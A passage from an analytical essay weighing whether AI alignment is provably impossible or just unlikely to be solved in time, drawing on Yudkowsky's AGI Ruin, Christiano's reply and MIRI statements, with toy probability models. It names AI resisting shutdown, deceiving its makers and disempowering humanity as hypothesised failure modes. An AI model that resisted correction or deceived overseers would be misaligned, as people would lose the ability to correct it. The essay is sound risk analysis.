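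Yet items 23 and 24 of the same list sound like impossibility claims. Item 23 reports that MIRI "tried and failed to find a coherent formula" for an agent that would let people shut it down without trying to get itself shut down. Item 24 calls two approaches to alignment "unsolvable for two different sets of reasons". One is to build an AI that wants exactly what humanity would want on reflection, so that nobody needs to supervise it. The other is to build a corrigible AI, which doesn't share all our values but lets us correct it.

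The explanations under item 24 mostly resolve its contradiction with the preface. Yudkowsky says human values are too complicated to teach on the first try, and that corrigibility "looks unworkable", though less unworkable than teaching human values. "Unsolvable" here means something like out of reach for us on the first try. Quoting the item without the preface makes a forecast look like an impossibility claim.

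He compares corrigibility to training a machine on arithmetic and then getting it to say, as a special case, that 222 + 222 = 555. Trainers could reward the machine for this answer, but it would also meet the same sum as 2 × 222, or in a question about two trains with 222 passengers each, and everything else it had learned would imply 444. Similarly, an AI that is good at getting things done will keep meeting situations in which being switched off would stop it. Training it to accept the off switch in one situation may not teach it to do so in others.

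The comparison also makes the case look stronger than it is. The answer 555 is provably false, since 444 = 555 implies that 0 = 111. An agent that prefers to let people switch it off contradicts no theorem, and Nayebi's agent with five rewards has that preference in a small game. Yudkowsky's claim, which may be right, is a prediction about how trained systems generalise. He grants that people could perhaps train the exception in one setting, but says it would be "incredibly likely to break" on new problems.

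The table gives the grounds for some of the main items.

| Item | Claim | Ground |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Alignment has to work on the first critical try | A forecast that failure at that level would kill everyone |
| 4 | There is a time limit | A forecast that five more groups could destroy the world within two years of the first |
| 7 | No weak, safe AI could stop others from building a dangerous one | Nobody has thought of one, and an argument that none should exist |
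| 13 | About half the alignment problems of superintelligence will first appear after deception does | A guess that deception comes in the middle of the order |
| 17, 19, 25 | Nobody can give an AI a chosen goal or read its thoughts | The state of knowledge in 2022 |
| 21, 22 | An AI's abilities will carry over to new situations better than its alignment | An argument, and the example of human evolution |
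| 23 | Corrigibility is unnatural for a capable agent | MIRI's failed search, and an argument |
| 24 | Both approaches are unsolvable | The complexity of human values, and the arithmetic comparison |

None of these is a proof. Item 23 draws on MIRI's corrigibility theorems, but those rule out certain simple designs and leave the general problem open. Yudkowsky considers item 3 the most important, writing that "practically all of the real lethality" comes from having one try.

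Item 7 relies most openly on a failed search. Yudkowsky thinks the first group to align an AGI must use it to stop everyone else from building an unaligned one. His deliberately exaggerated example is burning all the GPUs, the chips that AI runs on. People had looked for a milder act that an AI weak enough to be safe could perform, and he says they found none because "nothing like that exists". He also gives a reason, which is that such an act takes a great deal of power, and weakness can't be what makes an AI with that much power safe. That makes the claim plausible, but it covers every plan anyone might think of, and a few years of looking don't justify how sure he is.

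### One try, and what people can learn before it

Christiano (2022) answered the list in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, beginning with the points he accepts. He thinks powerful AI has a good chance of deliberately and irreversibly disempowering humanity, and that this is much more likely than humanity killing itself with destructive technology. He also thinks dangerous systems could plausibly exist soon, that people may not agree on the danger until it is already serious, and that the world could well respond badly even if they did.

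He accepts that people have to get alignment right the first time it really matters, but he thinks they can learn from experiments and failures before then. He also doubts that anyone needs a single decisive act. He thinks aligned AIs could lower the risk gradually by helping with alignment research and demonstrating how dangerous unaligned systems are.

The chance of success can depend heavily on how many problems stay hidden until a dangerous system exists. Suppose, with invented numbers, that alignment consists of 20 separate problems and that developers are sure to solve any problem they can study in advance. For each problem they first meet in a dangerous system, they have an 80% chance of having already dealt with it by luck or foresight. The chance of success is then 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, if ten problems stay hidden, and 64% if only two do.

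Yudkowsky agrees that people can learn a lot from weaker systems, but expects many problems to appear only in dangerous ones. For instance, an AI with no chance of overpowering its makers never has to decide whether to try. His estimate that about half of problems will appear only in dangerous systems is less convincing. He gets it by assuming that deception is a typical problem and that we know nothing else about the order in which problems appear. Researchers can also deliberately provoke a problem early. Yudkowsky replies that they would first have to foresee it, and that a solution that works on a weak system might fail on a strong one.

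Neither man's case depends on a theorem, nor do the later arguments. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On AGI Ruin*, wrote that having one try and having to hurry together make "an otherwise highly difficult but potentially solvable problem all but impossible". He found this plausible but was "in no way confident in it". Gabriel Alfour of Conjecture, an alignment company, told Christiano why he was pessimistic in a discussion the company held in December 2022. He mentioned a race between AI developers, a kind of difficulty that people are bad at dealing with, and the lack of time to get better at it.

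Other writers accept that the field is unprepared but still expect it to succeed. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* says that hardly anyone is doing serious work on aligning superhuman systems. Present methods depend on people supervising the AI, which they won't be able to do reliably once it surpasses them. But the essay calls this a solvable machine-learning problem on which researchers can do real science as models improve. Calling a problem solvable before anyone has solved it is also a forecast, and it needs reasons as much as Yudkowsky's "unsolvable" does.

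### "In time"

After *AGI Ruin*, MIRI's documents mostly stop calling approaches unsolvable and say that nobody will solve the problem soon enough. In TIME in March 2023, Yudkowsky wrote that humanity was "not on course to be prepared in any reasonable time window". In *A transcription of the TED talk by Eliezer Yudkowsky*, he says he tried to get the work started early so that people would be less rushed later, and adds, "I consider myself to have failed."

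In its April 2024 newsletter, MIRI (2024) said it was increasingly pessimistic that humanity would solve alignment "in time", but relatively more hopeful that governments would agree to halt the most advanced AI development. In its communications strategy, MIRI (2024) said it aimed to persuade major powers to shut down such development worldwide.

That aim is in tension with item 4 of *AGI Ruin*, which says we can't just "decide not to build AGI" because the chips are everywhere and the algorithms keep improving. Yudkowsky allowed for an exception if hardware and software progress both stopped completely worldwide, but he treated that as a remote possibility. By 2024 MIRI was campaigning for something close to such a halt. Its strategy update explains that policymakers had begun to discuss extinction seriously and that MIRI now thought governments might act. The claim about what was politically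 possible had weakened within two years because it described how governments were behaving in 2022.

In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Taken literally, the title means that extinction is certain no matter who builds superintelligence, when, or with what methods and understanding. The book's argument covers only superintelligence built with techniques and understanding like today's. MIRI's home page also limits the claim, saying that if anyone builds superintelligence "any time soon" with anything like current methods, extinction is "the most likely outcome".

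By 2026, MIRI was saying on its about page that alignment is "not on track" to be solved before the leading companies succeed. It calls for a halt to all work on AI "until such a time as the alignment problem has been solved", which implies that it does not consider the problem provably unsolvable.

There is little evidence that readers took any of this for a proof. Mowshowitz and *Don't die with dignity* both described the claim as one about difficulty and lack of time. One reader who welcomed MIRI's (2024) new strategy agreed that technical solutions were very unlikely to come fast enough, and concluded that people would have to slow the rest of AI down. A commenter on the MIRI (2024) post treated the claim as a prediction, saying that if real progress turned out to be easier than MIRI expected, people should trust MIRI less on other subjects.

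Großmann reads MIRI the opposite way. He quotes its call to stop until alignment is solved, and objects that MIRI treats alignment as a problem that can be solved once and for all.

These readers all wrote careful replies, so they may not be typical. Someone who saw only the word "unsolvable" or the title of the book could easily infer a stronger claim. Scientific American's *AI Safety Research Only Enables the Dangers of Runaway Superintelligence* says in its subtitle that AI "will become inscrutable and uncontrollable", though there is no evidence that the claim came from MIRI.

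Some people's forecasts have also changed a lot. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that David Dalrymple, a programme director at a British government research agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%. Another researcher left his safety job because he thought current methods would be enough. Transformer argues instead that some of the biggest problems are far from solved. Either side could be wrong, but evidence about how AI systems behave couldn't have changed anyone's forecast this much if the pessimism rested on a theorem.

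### What ten years of failure show

MIRI's failures are still evidence that alignment is impossible, and a simple model shows how much they should count. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 problems that look as hard as alignment have no solution, and that researchers have a 5% chance each year of solving each of the others. After ten years, about 539 of the 900 solvable problems will still be open, along with all 100 unsolvable ones. Ten years of failure therefore raise the chance that a problem is unsolvable from 10% (100 of 1,000) to about 16% (100 of 639).

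If researchers had a 30% chance each year, they would fail for ten years on only about 25 of the 900 solvable problems. Then 100 of the 125 open problems would be unsolvable, or 80%. In general, if u is the starting probability that a problem is unsolvable and p is the yearly chance of solving it if it is solvable, then after n years of failure

P(unsolvable) = u / (u + (1 − u)(1 − p)ⁿ).

The table gives the result after ten years.

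| Starting chance that the problem is unsolvable | 1% a year | 5% a year | 30% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.1% | 1.7% | 26% |
| 10% | 11% | 16% | 80% |
| 50% | 53% | 63% | 97% |

Failed attempts are strong evidence of impossibility only for someone who expected them to find a solution if one existed. If you search for your keys for an hour without finding them, they probably aren't there if you searched a small flat, but you have learned very little if you searched a forest. MIRI has long said that alignment is extremely hard, so it should treat its own failures as only weak evidence that no solution exists.

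In practice, nobody knows how hard the problem was to begin with. Suppose that 100 of the 1,000 problems are unsolvable, 450 are hard (each with a 5% chance of being solved per year) and 450 are fairly easy (30% per year). After ten years about 382 are still open, of which 26% are unsolvable, 71% are hard and 3% are easy. Failure has nearly ruled out that an open problem is easy. It has raised the chance that the problem is unsolvable from 10% to 26%, but it is mainly evidence that the problem is hard, which has gone from 45% to 71%.

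The model also assumes that people made a serious attempt every year, and Soares wasn't sure that MIRI's attempt had been serious. Suppose there was a 50% chance that a project was so badly run, or its theory so mistaken, that it would have failed even if the problem was solvable. Suppose also that a sound project had a 30% chance of success each year. Then ten years of failure would raise the probability of impossibility from 10% to only 18%, compared with 80% if the project was certainly sound.

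The yearly chance of finding a solution can change as well. Someone who in 1637 thought there was a 10% chance that Fermat's Last Theorem had no proof, and gave mathematicians a 1% chance each year of finding a proof if there was one, would have put the chance that none existed at about 80% by 1993. Wiles completed his proof the following year, using tools that hadn't existed for most of that time. AI could likewise give alignment researchers new tools, but it could also bring the deadline closer, so the net effect is hard to guess.

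Pessimism about the deadline needs much weaker assumptions. If a problem is certainly solvable and has a 5% chance of being solved each year, it still has a 60% chance of staying open for the next ten years. If ten years of failure have already raised the chance that it is unsolvable to 16%, the chance that it stays open for ten more is 16% + 84% × 60%, or about 66%. Certainty that a solution exists would lower that only to 60%.

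Having one try makes things worse. If the problem is solvable, there is a 40% chance that somebody finds what looks like a solution within the ten years. If half of such solutions fail when people first rely on them, the chance of success is 20%. This is a bleak forecast for a solvable problem, and it uses no impossibility result. But a pessimist who argues this way has to defend the 5%, the ten years and the 50%, which are all guesses.

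### Research and a halt under each diagnosis

"Proved impossible" and "unsolved in time" call for different research, though they can sound equally hopeless. If a theorem of the kind described in the previous section ruled out alignment, nobody should spend money looking for methods it covers. Researchers would do better to challenge its assumptions, as they did with Löb's theorem, or to find out whether a weaker requirement would be acceptable.

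More research and more time both make a solution more likely if the problem is merely unsolved, but neither helps if it is impossible. If the yearly chance of a solution is 5%, the problem has a 60% chance of staying open for ten years. Doubling the yearly chance to 10% cuts that to 35%, and doubling the time to twenty years cuts it to 36%.

The Scientific American headline that safety research "only enables" the danger fits the first diagnosis. If nobody can control superintelligence, work that makes people feel safer about building it does harm. On the second diagnosis, the same research could eventually make superintelligence safe. It might still encourage companies to go ahead too early, but that is a reason to restrain the companies.

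A deadline does affect which research is worth doing. With a hundred years, MIRI could have kept its 2017 project going and looked for the mistake. But it made sense to drop a project its leaders thought too slow when they had perhaps ten or fifteen years, even if it might eventually have worked.

Both diagnoses can justify halting AI development, but for different lengths of time. An impossibility would call for a permanent ban. If a ban has a 2% chance of collapsing each year, it has a 36% chance of lasting fifty years and a 13% chance of lasting a hundred. A permanent ban would also deny people whatever a safe superintelligence could have given them.

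A halt that lasts until someone finds a solution has an end. Suppose again that the problem is solvable, with a 5% chance of being solved each year. Without a halt, and with ten years left, the chance of solving it in time is 40%. With a halt that has a 2% chance of collapsing each year, the chance of solving it before the halt collapses is about 72%. The halt is therefore well worth having, even though it would probably collapse some day if no solution came.

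This assumes alignment research continues at the same pace during the halt. Christiano's point about learning from experiments suggests it might slow down, if researchers learn most from the newest and most capable systems. If the halt reduced the yearly chance to 2.5%, the chance of success would be about 56%, which is still better than 40%. If it reduced the yearly chance to 1%, the chance of success would be about 34%, and the halt would do more harm than good. Somebody who wants a halt because alignment is unsolved therefore has to explain how research would continue during it, while somebody who thinks alignment is impossible does not.

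Großmann objects that waiting for a solution "that may never come" could delay measures that people need now, such as making institutions more resilient to disruption from AI. But governments could take those measures during a halt, and MIRI's call doesn't require them to wait. His objection has more force against the word "solved". *AGI Ruin* counts any outcome with survivors as a success, and no government would lift a ban on that basis. MIRI says on its home page only that the halt should last "as long as necessary". A treaty would have to specify a test for ending the halt and who would apply it.
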